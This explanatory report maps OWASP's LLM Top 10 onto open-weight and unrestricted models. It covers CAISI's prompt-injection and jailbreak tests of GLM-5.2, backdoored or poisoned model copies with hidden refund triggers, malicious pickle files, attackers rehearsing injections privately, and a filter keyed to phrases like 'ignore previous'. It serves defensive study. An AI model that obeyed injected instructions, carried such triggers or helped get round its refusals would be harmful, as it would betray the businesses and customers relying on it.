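Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the company was still hosting other unrestricted models from the same uploader, as well as models that other people promoted for attacks. It didn't explain why it treated them differently. An uploader might reasonably conclude that a more discreet name is enough to avoid removal.

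Hosts also have too many models to check by hand. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, Hugging Face works with a security firm that scans uploaded models for malicious code. The scans protect the person who downloads the file, but they don't show what the model will write when someone asks for malware. The problem also extends to image tools. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked.

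### The case for unrestricted models

People who make and use unrestricted models say that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. A security tester may need to write the same attack code as a criminal. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. A terrorism researcher added that police could use them to simulate attacks. Refusals by leading American models also hindered Hugging Face when it investigated its July breach.

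Some makers object in principle to letting a few companies decide what everyone else may ask. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a model is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He also argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever.

A language model can offer more than a search engine does. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, testers counted help only when it went beyond what web searches would provide, and many answers did. A model can also encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some unrestricted models respond to violent plans with enthusiasm, which he worries could push an isolated person further.

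Critics also distinguish between being able to remove refusals and handing out models without them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that offering the finished models to everyone is a different matter. Production of these models surged once a single command could remove refusals, which supports his view because it shows that even modest effort had been holding people back.

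Vetted access could meet many of the practical needs. A host could check that someone works in security before letting them download an unrestricted model, much as Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Some uploaders on Hugging Face already make users accept conditions before downloading, which is a much weaker check. Vetting would fail if even one approved user shared the file, and it wouldn't satisfy people who object to a company deciding who gets approved.

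## Rewriting the entries for open-weight models

The readers of a security list include organisations that run open-weight models, organisations that face attackers who use them, and organisations that host the files for others to download. Some belong to more than one group. Hugging Face, for example, hosts models and has also run GLM-5.2 itself. OWASP's LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, so it mainly serves organisations that run one.

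### A customer-support assistant on three models

Suppose an online retailer has an assistant that answers customers' messages, looks up their orders, searches the help pages and issues refunds of up to $50 without approval. The retailer could use a closed model through the provider's service. It could download an official open-weight model and run it on its own servers. Or it could download a modified copy of that model from a redistributor who has compressed it to run on cheaper hardware and removed some of its refusals.

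The table goes through the ten 2026 entries, assuming the assistant has the same permissions in each case.

| Entry | Official open-weight model, compared with the closed model | Modified copy, compared with the official model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Rises. The provider's filters are gone, and attackers can practise on an identical model | Probably rises. The changes may have weakened its resistance |
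| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Falls, because customers' messages no longer go to the provider. The retailer's own logs can still leak | Same, unless code in the download sends data out |
| 3. Excessive agency | Same. The retailer still decides what the assistant can do | Same permissions, but a planted behaviour could abuse them |
| 4. Supply chain | Rises and moves to the retailer, which has to check the files and the software that runs them | Rises sharply. A third party has changed the files |
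| 5. Data and model poisoning | Same for the developer's training. Moves to the retailer for any fine-tuning it does | Rises. The redistributor could have added a hidden trigger |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Moves from the retailer's bill to its servers, which an attacker can overload | Falls slightly if the compressed model needs less computing |
| 7. Misinformation | Depends on which model is more accurate | Rises. Compression and retraining can both cause errors |
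| 8. Hidden context exposure | Falls slightly, because the provider no longer sees the instructions. Customers can still extract them | Rises slightly if the copy is more willing to recite them |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Same if the retailer already ran its own document search. Otherwise moves to the retailer | Same, unless the redistributor also supplies the search model |
| 10. Improper output handling | Same. The retailer's website still has to check the output | Same check, but the copy may be more willing to write harmful code |

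Prompt injection is a greater risk with open-weight models partly because attackers can test their messages privately. Every failed attempt on a closed model passes through the provider's systems, which may flag it. If attackers know which open-weight model the retailer uses, they can try thousands of messages on their own copy and send the retailer only the one that worked. They would still have to guess the assistant's instructions, and their tests would be less realistic if the retailer had fine-tuned its model.

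With an open-weight model, Unbounded Consumption uses up server capacity instead of running up a bill. Suppose an attacker sends six messages a minute, each of which makes the model produce 20,000 tokens. With a closed model, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the attack would cost the retailer an extra $1,728 a day. With an open-weight model on a server that produces 2,000 tokens a second, it would leave no capacity for real customers. The retailer therefore needs a spending cap for the closed model and a limit on each customer's share of the server for the open-weight one. The entry also covers cloning a model through queries, which matters little when anyone can download the original.

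Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control as reasons for adopting open-weight models, but warns that many organisations don't address the risks. The privacy gained by running a model in-house is also easy to lose. *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10, Translated for Self-Hosted AI* (2026), by a blogger who runs models at home, gives the example of a document search that covers a whole personal folder and quotes bank statements to anyone with access to the chat box.

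The retailer can also inspect an open-weight model by running as many tests as it likes and recording the model's internal activity. However, being able to read the model's billions of weights doesn't mean the retailer understands how they will make it behave. The retailer also takes on work that the provider used to share. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists this work as access controls, logging, monitoring, testing and policy enforcement.

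### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

How much the risk of prompt injection rises depends on the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is useful here because the agency set up the model much as a company would, downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own servers without added filters. For the security and safeguard tests, it ran the American closed models with the filters that ordinary customers get.

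| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with published attacks | Four attacker goals, each tried through emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | One goal and one route, with five runs of a program that searches for better attacks | Held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed models |
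| Malicious hacking requests | 30 single requests with a clearly harmful purpose, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak |
| Building exploits | Ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, with and without jailbreaks | Answered more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models |

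The hijacking tests matter most to the retailer because they used an agent that reads messages and documents from other people. CAISI chose the best public attack for each model on one set of examples and measured it on another, so a lucky attack couldn't distort the result. Resisting all the public attacks is a good sign, but a developer can train a model against known attacks. The tailored attacks are a better guide to open-weight models, since anyone can run a similar search on their own computer. But CAISI tried only one goal and one route in that test, and filters may explain part of why the closed models did better.

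GLM-5.2 turned down most requests that stated a harmful purpose, but helped build exploits when the task didn't sound malicious. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference between this result and CAISI's result on its 30 requests. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

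Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a jailbreak that gets a reply isn't necessarily useful to an attacker. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse, because it tested only prompts and left the model's trained refusals in place. The results therefore don't cover the modified copy the retailer is considering. The retailer would have to repeat the tests on that copy, even if it had the same name as the official model.

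### Files that run code

Many model files use pickle, a format for saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file can also contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. HackerDNA calls this the most reliable way to take over a machine through a model file. If the retailer opened a malicious pickle file on the server that stores its orders, the attacker could take over that server without having to fool the assistant.

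Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and a description of how they are arranged, so opening the file doesn't run code. The rest of the download may still be dangerous, because some models come with their own Python code. HackerDNA adds that a file in ONNX, another alternative to pickle, can hide a backdoor in the model's calculations.

Converting a model to a safer format gives attackers another opening. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 サプライチェーン (Supply Chain)*, the Japanese version of the 2025 entry, cites research by the security company HiddenLayer showing that an attacker could hijack a conversion service at Hugging Face and tamper with the models people submitted to it. The retailer would then receive a file in the recommended format with altered weights.

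### Altered copies and hidden triggers

A file can be safe to open and still contain a corrupted model. The same OWASP entry cites PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security. The company edited an open-weight model to give a false answer about the first moon landing while behaving normally on other subjects. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the real developer's.

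A hidden trigger is harder to find than a false fact, because the model misbehaves only when it sees a particular input. Suppose the redistributor trained its copy to approve a refund whenever a message contains three chosen words in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible phrases, and trying them all at a million tests a day would take more than 340,000 years. Testers might find the trigger sooner if the model also reacts to similar phrases, but finding nothing would be very weak evidence that the model has no trigger.

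If the retailer does find a trigger, it can't patch the model like ordinary software. HackerDNA says the remedy is to check the data again, retrain the model or replace it. The $50 refund limit and the cap on refunds per customer protect the retailer better than more tests would, because they keep losses small even if a trigger works. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition, Michael Bargury similarly advises companies to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

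It can also be hard to tell where a modified copy came from. One person may fine-tune a model, another may blend it with a second model, and a third may compress the result and rename it. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* already names open models, new fine-tuning methods and models that run on users' devices as sources of new risk. Adding a separate scenario for modified copies to the entry would help, because a team that has checked the original developer may think it has finished checking.

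### What hashes, signatures and AI bills of materials prove

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. The retailer has to get the expected hash from a source it trusts, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page may also be able to replace the hash beside it.

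tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026) explains that a digital signature lets a company check who produced a model file, as well as whether it is the file the company meant to run. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project reached version 1.0 in April 2025, with a specification developed by Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer.

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the original model, datasets and adapters. It is most useful after something goes wrong. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with accurate lists can quickly find the products that depend on it.

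| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches a known file | Whether the known file is safe |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the signer is honest or someone stole the key |
| AI bill of materials | What the supplier says is in the model | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Malware scan | The file contains no harmful code that the scanner recognises | How the model will behave |

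These checks work well for the official model, provided the developer signs it. The retailer can confirm that it has the developer's file, and then only has to decide whether it trusts the developer. The checks are much less useful for the modified copy. Compression changes the weights, so the hash won't match the original even if the redistributor did nothing wrong. A valid signature would show that the redistributor made the copy, but a dishonest redistributor can also sign a file.

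If the retailer only wants a smaller model, it can avoid this problem by downloading the signed original and compressing it in-house. It should then record the new hash and sign the result, so that nobody can swap the file later unnoticed. The retailer can also compare this clean version with any copy it receives from elsewhere.

Some checks mainly slow attackers down. According to SC Media, a scanner can block a new adapter until a person has reviewed it, and the log helps a team trace a bad file. SC Media also recommends encrypting models that run on phones and other devices, and stopping the program if someone changes the model.

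### What hosting platforms can add

A platform that distributes weights is part of other organisations' supply chains, so it needs different advice from the retailer. It could block account names that closely resemble those of well-known developers, and show which original a copy came from and whether its signature is valid. It could also keep the hashes of malicious files it has removed and use them to reject repeat uploads.

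Hash matching wouldn't catch a new version with even one changed weight, so the platform would also need a way to warn people who have already downloaded a harmful file. Sensitive Information Disclosure and Unbounded Consumption apply directly to companies that run models for customers, because these companies hold customers' messages and have to prevent one customer from using up the computing that others have paid for.

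### An organisation with no language model

Suppose a freight company has no language model in its systems. A criminal runs an unrestricted model on a rented server and uses it to study the company's website and staff profiles. The model writes a convincing query about an invoice, and an accounts clerk opens the attachment. The model then helps the criminal explore the network and find the backups.

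None of the ten OWASP entries covers this. The email isn't prompt injection, because there is no model for it to influence. The clerk believed something false, but Misinformation concerns errors from a model that the organisation or its users rely on. If a customer sent the company a questionnaire based on the list, the company could truthfully answer "not applicable" ten times and still face an attacker who can work faster and write better than before.

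### A new entry, an assumption or a technique

OWASP could add an entry called something like "Attackers' Use of Unrestricted Models". People would notice it, and it would appear in training courses and procurement forms. But it would take one of the list's ten places, and a developer couldn't fix it or test a product for it. The usual defences, such as checking payment requests by phone and keeping backups offline, are outside the scope of an LLM application. Incident data would rarely help rank it, since victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

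Alternatively, the list could begin with an assumption about what attackers can do, which maintainers could use when judging every entry. For instance, they might rate prompt injection as more likely if they assumed that attackers could rehearse on the same model. They could also update the assumption between editions without a new vote. The main drawbacks are that many readers skip introductions and that an assumption has no entry number for an auditor to put on a form.

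The third option is to describe the behaviour as a technique in a catalogue of attacks. MITRE ATT&CK already does this under T1588.007, "Artificial Intelligence", part of a broader technique called Obtain Capabilities. As of April 2026, it covered attackers who get access to generative AI to research targets, write basic scripts, deceive people or develop malicious programs. The criminal who attacked the freight company did most of these things.

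ATT&CK says that defenders can't easily prevent this technique because it happens outside their systems. It suggests looking for the results instead, such as phishing emails. This advice is sensible, but the technique would make a poor OWASP entry because the list is supposed to offer defences that developers can build.

MITRE has continued to expand this part of ATT&CK. Hermes Codex, a small security site, reports that version 19 added Query Public AI Services (T1682) and Generate Content (T1683). The text published by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense mentions attackers who use AI to translate messages into a target's language or imitate a trusted sender. In October 2026, MITRE added more AI-related techniques and the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in version 20.

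ATLAS fits less well because it concentrates on attacks against AI systems. MITRE ATLAS (2026) includes a technique for acquiring public models, but says attackers frequently use them to tailor attacks to a victim's model. MITRE D3FEND's *Obtain Capabilities* similarly defines another ATLAS technique as adapting software to target an AI-enabled system. Both techniques suit someone who rehearses an attack against the retailer's assistant, but the freight company has no AI system to attack.

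The best solution is probably to state the assumption in the OWASP list and refer readers to ATT&CK for the details. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition already has an appendix that maps its entries to ATT&CK, but the freight company has no entry to start from. A reference to ATT&CK in the introduction would solve that. MITRE could also record whether each attacker used an account with a closed provider or a private copy of the model. T1588.007 doesn't separate the two, and only the account leaves records that might help investigators.

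### Documented use by attackers

As of April 2026, ATT&CK listed five examples under T1588.007, two from the same report on attacks in Poland. Only one of the five clearly involved an open-weight model. APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, used a malicious program called LAMEHUG, which uses a language model to generate commands to run on infected computers. Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025 that the program used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's service. Requests to an outside service can leave records, so the group didn't use the main advantage of open weights, which is being able to run the model privately.

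Another of the five was a campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent. In Poland, nonsensical comments in a destructive program led investigators to believe that a language model had written it. Such comments can't show which model wrote the program or whether that model ran on a private machine.

Criminals have also sold access to open-weight models. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported on two versions of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other on xAI's Grok, a closed model.

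More recently, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that people on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Some told it that they wanted to protect their company from attacks, and others got it to explain how to bypass its own limits. The posts show interest in using the model for hacking, but not how many of these people went on to attack anyone.

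Researchers' prototypes can also be mistaken for real attacks. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. Anyone counting cases should therefore record both which model the program used and whether there was a victim.

### How much an unrestricted model adds

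The marginal risk of an unrestricted model is the risk it adds by letting attackers do things they couldn't do as well by other means. Estimates of this risk should compare the model with ordinary hacking tools and with closed models that attackers can trick, since both will remain available whatever happens to open weights.

The marginal risk of open-weight models is probably close to zero for a single fraudulent email, because a criminal can ask a closed model for a polite message about an overdue invoice in a request that need not look suspicious. Closed models' safeguards can also fail to block more harmful requests. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work across many kinds of request, in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

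An unrestricted model should help attackers more with long attacks than with short ones. If every request to a closed model carried a 0.1% chance that the provider would ban the account, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of completing 100 requests without a ban, but only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000. A private model has no account to ban. The calculation overstates the difference, though, because a banned attacker can open another account and continue. Flagged violations also didn't stop the man in Uren's article.

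In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks bans matter less than the logs closed providers keep of what their customers ask. Investigators may later use these logs to learn an attacker's methods, goals and targets. He argues that this risk has held attackers back and that GLM-5.2 removes it, because a group can run the model privately on eight data-centre chips. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, much as they already sell stolen passwords.

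His argument is plausible but hard to test. If attackers were avoiding closed models because of the logs, the attacks they chose not to carry out would leave no evidence. Some serious attackers used Claude anyway, including those behind the Mexican breach. One reader replied to Saxe that DeepSeek V4 was already very capable, yet attackers hadn't taken it up as much as Claude Code. The reader suggested that large models are still hard to run and that attackers worry an outside host would monitor them.

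Lack of skill limits attackers too. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in use weren't very good. He said attackers' ability to use AI on a large scale hadn't caught up with their desire to. But a better model could reduce the skill they need, so this limit may not last.

Refusals can make a large difference on some tasks. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on it. Developers of closed models can also patch jailbreaks, so an attacker who needs the same kind of help every day for a year would value a model that never changes, even if a closed one were slightly better.

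People also disagree about whether defenders gain as much as attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. This matters a good deal for the freight company, which may have no staff who could use an open-weight model for defence.

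Some of the most prominent warnings about open-weight models come from companies with a commercial interest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may be right, but OpenAI competes with those models.

The marginal risk therefore seems small for brief, ordinary fraud and larger for long attacks in which the need for secrecy and repeated refusals would otherwise hinder the attacker. OWASP could include this in the assumption at the front of its list, for example: "Assume that an attacker can privately run a capable model with no refusals for as long as an attack takes, and can rehearse on any open-weight model that you use." The freight company could act on the first half of that sentence by checking that its defences still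 work when an attack goes on for a long time. The retailer could act on the second half by testing its assistant with tailored attacks.

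## Moving tests, mappings and rules to a new edition

OWASP reports that the 2026 edition was downloaded more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, but downloading it doesn't make a product safer. To benefit, the retailer with the support assistant has to update its tests, its scanner's settings, the questions it sends to suppliers and the form its auditor fills in. Different people usually look after each of these and rarely change editions on the same day, so a company may work with two editions at once for months.

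### One code with three meanings

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the codes move whenever the ranking changes.

| Code | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
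| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
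| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

Suppose a tester wrote "LLM03: fixed" in a 2025 report after the retailer started checking the hashes of its model files. In October 2026, a new security manager looks up LLM03 in the new edition, finds Excessive Agency and concludes that someone has reviewed the assistant's power to issue refunds, when nobody has. The mistake is easy to miss because the note makes sense under either edition.

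Changes in numbering between editions cause problems for journalists and toolmakers. In its report on the 2026 edition, Cyber Security News lists Unbounded Consumption as LLM10, which was its number in 2025. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a guide to sample software from Amazon's cloud business, requires exactly one OWASP code per risk, and the codes have no year. Once the software moves to the new edition, old and new records with the same code will refer to different risks. The one-code limit is also awkward, since Shifat and colleagues needed several labels for 37 of their 100 advisories.

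OWASP's full identifiers include the year, as in LLM03:2025 and LLM03:2026, which prevents confusion between editions. Respan advises testers to record the edition with every finding and publishes a migration table that traces each entry back to 2023. Software can use such a table to translate most codes. A person still has to decide where an old finding on Insecure Plugin Design belongs, because Respan's table splits that entry between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain.

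Translating a code doesn't mean the old test result still counts. A useful migration table would also show how much of each result carries over:

| 2025 entry | 2026 entry | What a 2025 pass still covers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM09, same name | Everything tested, if the product hasn't changed |
| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | The system prompt, but not tool descriptions or other hidden material |
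| LLM05 Improper Output Handling | LLM10, same name | The outputs tested, but perhaps not terminal windows or images that load automatically |
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01, same name | The routes tested, which may not include audio or stored memory |

The retailer should keep the codes in its old reports and add the year. If it replaced them with 2026 codes, the reports would seem to cover tests that nobody ran.

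### Research that uses older editions

Researchers can take longer to switch than companies. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a September survey of web security, used the 2025 edition, in which LLM03 is Supply Chain. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis from a month later, used the 2023 edition, in which LLM03 is Training Data Poisoning. LLM03 has a third meaning in the new list.

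Some of this delay is unavoidable. A survey takes months to write, and the 2026 edition was only weeks old when Singh and colleagues' paper came out. Malik, Huang and Dawson also wrote their book, *AI-Native LLM Security* (2025), before the 2025 edition was available, so they had to add an appendix matching the 2023 entries to those of 2025. The book came out in December 2025, 13 months after the 2025 edition and eight months before the 2026 edition.

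An old edition does no harm when a paper uses it only as background. For example, Maloyan's thesis covers attacks on language models that grade other models' answers. Having seven different models vote on each grade cut the attackers' success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%, and that result doesn't depend on OWASP's numbering. The thesis also names the edition in the title of its OWASP table.

A risk code copied out of context can point to the wrong risk in a new edition. Maloyan recommends auditing training data against LLM03 and restricting plugins' permissions against LLM07. Copying these recommendations into a 2026 security plan would wrongly list training data audits as a defence against excessive agency and plugin restrictions as a defence against misinformation.

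An old edition can also make coverage look more complete than it is. Singh and colleagues compare how fully 11 earlier surveys cover the ten 2025 entries. A survey with full marks for System Prompt Leakage may still not discuss tool descriptions, which the 2026 entry includes.

### Maiorano's test of defences

When the retailer moves its tests to a new edition, it helps to know which defence each result depends on. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, studied this in June for five of the 2025 entries, using four simple imitations of chatbots:

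- The first had no defences.
- The second had a refusal filter that looked for eight well-known attack patterns, such as "ignore previous".
- The third had budget controls, which capped the length of answers, allowed only one model and accepted five requests a second.
- The fourth had the filter and the budget controls, required a login to see its tools, and removed passwords and personal data from messages.

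A scanner sent 17 scripted attacks to each chatbot and counted the signs of weakness. One attack could produce several. Ten runs on each chatbot gave identical counts:

| 2025 entry | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
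| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The budget controls cannot recognise an injection or a leaked password. They seem to deal with four of the five entries because the scanner sent its attacks so quickly that it hit the limit of five requests a second, and the chatbot rejected the rest. When Maiorano sent attacks more slowly in a second experiment, the controls blocked none of them. A company that relied on the first result could expose its data just by raising the limit for a busy customer.

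The second experiment used 60 attacks and 300 rewordings of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded each attack five times, with instructions to keep its purpose and avoid its telltale words. The table shows how many the refusal filter blocked.

| 2025 entry | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 4 of 20 | 5 of 100 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 2 of 8 | 0 of 40 |
| The other three entries | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 |

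Rewording the attacks cut the filter's success against prompt injection from 20% to 5%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 100 rewordings came from only 20 attacks, and Maiorano checked by hand whether the attacks kept their purpose in only 15 of the full set of 300 rewordings. A drop is still expected, because the filter looks for particular phrases and Gemini was told to avoid them when rewording.

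The results for the original wording are more worrying. In the first experiment, the filter stopped all six prompt injection attacks. If those six had been a random sample of the attacks the chatbot might face, the retailer could be 95% confident that no more than about 39% would get through (1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39). In the second experiment, 16 of 20 attacks got through before any rewording. The first six were mostly famous tricks that the filter's patterns covered, so stopping them showed little about how the filter would handle other attacks.

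Maiorano also concludes that budget controls resist rewording. A spending cap probably does, because it counts tokens regardless of their meaning. But the experiment can't confirm this, since the controls blocked 0% of the slower attacks both before and after rewording.

A real Gemini model behind the full set of defences blocked exactly the same share of attacks as the filter alone, and Maiorano found no measurable benefit from the model's own safety training. However, an attack counted as blocked only if the reply contained the filter's standard refusal or the server rejected the request. A refusal in Gemini's own words would have counted as a failure to block, so the result provides very little evidence about Gemini's safety training.

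### The Llama benchmark

*Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, January 2026) covers all ten 2025 entries, with ten hostile prompts for each. Shahin and Alsmadi tested five general Llama models and five Llama Guard models, which Meta designed to classify messages as safe or unsafe. They showed each model a prompt, asked "is this prompt safe or not?" and counted a success if the answer contained the word "unsafe".

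| Model | Type | Prompts labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | Guard | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | General | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | General | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 54% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Guard | 33% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B-INT8 | Guard | 28% |
| Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision | Guard | 28% |
| Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B | Guard | 7% |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | General | 0% |
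| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 0% |

Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that small, specialised models often do better at security than large general ones. The best model was also fast, at 0.165 seconds per prompt. But they give no false-alarm rate, and a model that labelled every prompt unsafe would have scored very well. Flagging too many prompts could explain how a small general model beat four of the five specialised ones. Testing the same models on a hundred harmless prompts would help show whether it does.

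The benchmark measures whether a model recognises an attack, not whether the attack works. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled all ten prompt injections unsafe, but none of the ten attempts to extract a system prompt. Shahin and Alsmadi describe it as highly resilient to prompt injection and almost entirely vulnerable to system prompt extraction. However, the model had no system prompt to protect, and a model that can label an injection may still follow it. The results are most useful to someone choosing a model to screen incoming messages.

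The paper uses the 2025 categories but cites OWASP's older project page, which Respan says is now an archive of the 2023 list. A reader who looked up LLM02 there would find Insecure Output Handling instead of Sensitive Information Disclosure.

Giving all 100 prompts their 2026 codes would take a few minutes, but a benchmark relabeled this way would still contain only text and would not test whether an instruction survives in memory until the next session.

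### Why a passed test gets old

Old tests may be too narrow even where an entry's name and number stayed the same. According to Respan, the 2026 entry on Sensitive Information Disclosure treats logs, the data a model sends to its tools, and the timing of replies as ways for information to leak. A test that checks only the assistant's final answer would miss all of these.

Developers can also train models against published attacks, so the retailer's score on the same test set could rise each year without its customers' data becoming any safer.

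The product changes too. If the retailer lets its assistant read attached photos, the prompt injection tests the assistant passed earlier don't cover attacks through those photos. A test result therefore applies to one version of the product on one date, and the retailer needs to know both before relying on it.

### Crosswalks to fixed versions

Crosswalks help companies that already follow another framework and don't want to start again with OWASP's list. The 2025 edition put links to other frameworks under each entry. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition replaced them with a single appendix covering nine frameworks:

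- MITRE ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI, AI 600-1
- the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix
- OWASP's own agentic Top 10, its list of data security risks for generative AI, and AIVSS

The appendix refers to a fixed version of each framework, so an auditor can open the text OWASP used and check whether the mapping makes sense. Otherwise, MITRE could change the scope of a technique, and the link would point to something OWASP had never reviewed.

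Fixed versions also go out of date, but anyone can see that they have. MITRE added AI-related techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026, so an appendix published in August can't include them. ATLAS now changes every month. The retailer can keep using the appendix for its annual audit, but it should take new test ideas from the latest ATLAS release.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project also maintains a larger crosswalk, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. That gives 1,275 possible pairings of a vulnerability with a framework, compared with 90 in the appendix. If each framework changed once every 18 months, one of the 25 would change about every three weeks, and somebody would have to check the affected links each time to keep the crosswalk reliable.

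A link in a crosswalk means that two items are related, not that a company that has addressed one is covered for the other. Singh and colleagues match Prompt Injection to five CWE weaknesses, including CWE-79, in which a website lets an attacker's code run in a visitor's browser, and CWE-1427, which concerns language models directly. A product without CWE-79 can still obey an instruction hidden in an email.

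Links can also be ambiguous in the other direction. Singh and colleagues match CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information, to both Sensitive Information Disclosure and System Prompt Leakage, so software can't use a CWE-200 finding alone to determine which OWASP entry to assign. They found no CWE match for Misinformation, so a company that tracks its work only by CWE number could lose that entry.

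### Attack types in the EU AI Act

A legislature that names attacks in a law has the same problem as OWASP, but laws take much longer to revise. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. Providers must take measures against these "where appropriate".

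The European Commission's 2021 draft named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Legislators added the others before adopting the law in 2024, but not prompt injection, even though ChatGPT had been public for more than a year.

That omission probably matters less than it seems. The Act describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which could include a hidden instruction. The same paragraph requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This general duty would cover an attack on a recruitment assistant whatever security specialists called it. The duty fits excessive agency less well, because a system can have too many permissions without anyone attacking it. The Act's rules on human oversight cover part of that risk.

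Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The retailer's support assistant probably isn't high-risk, so Article 15 may never apply to it.

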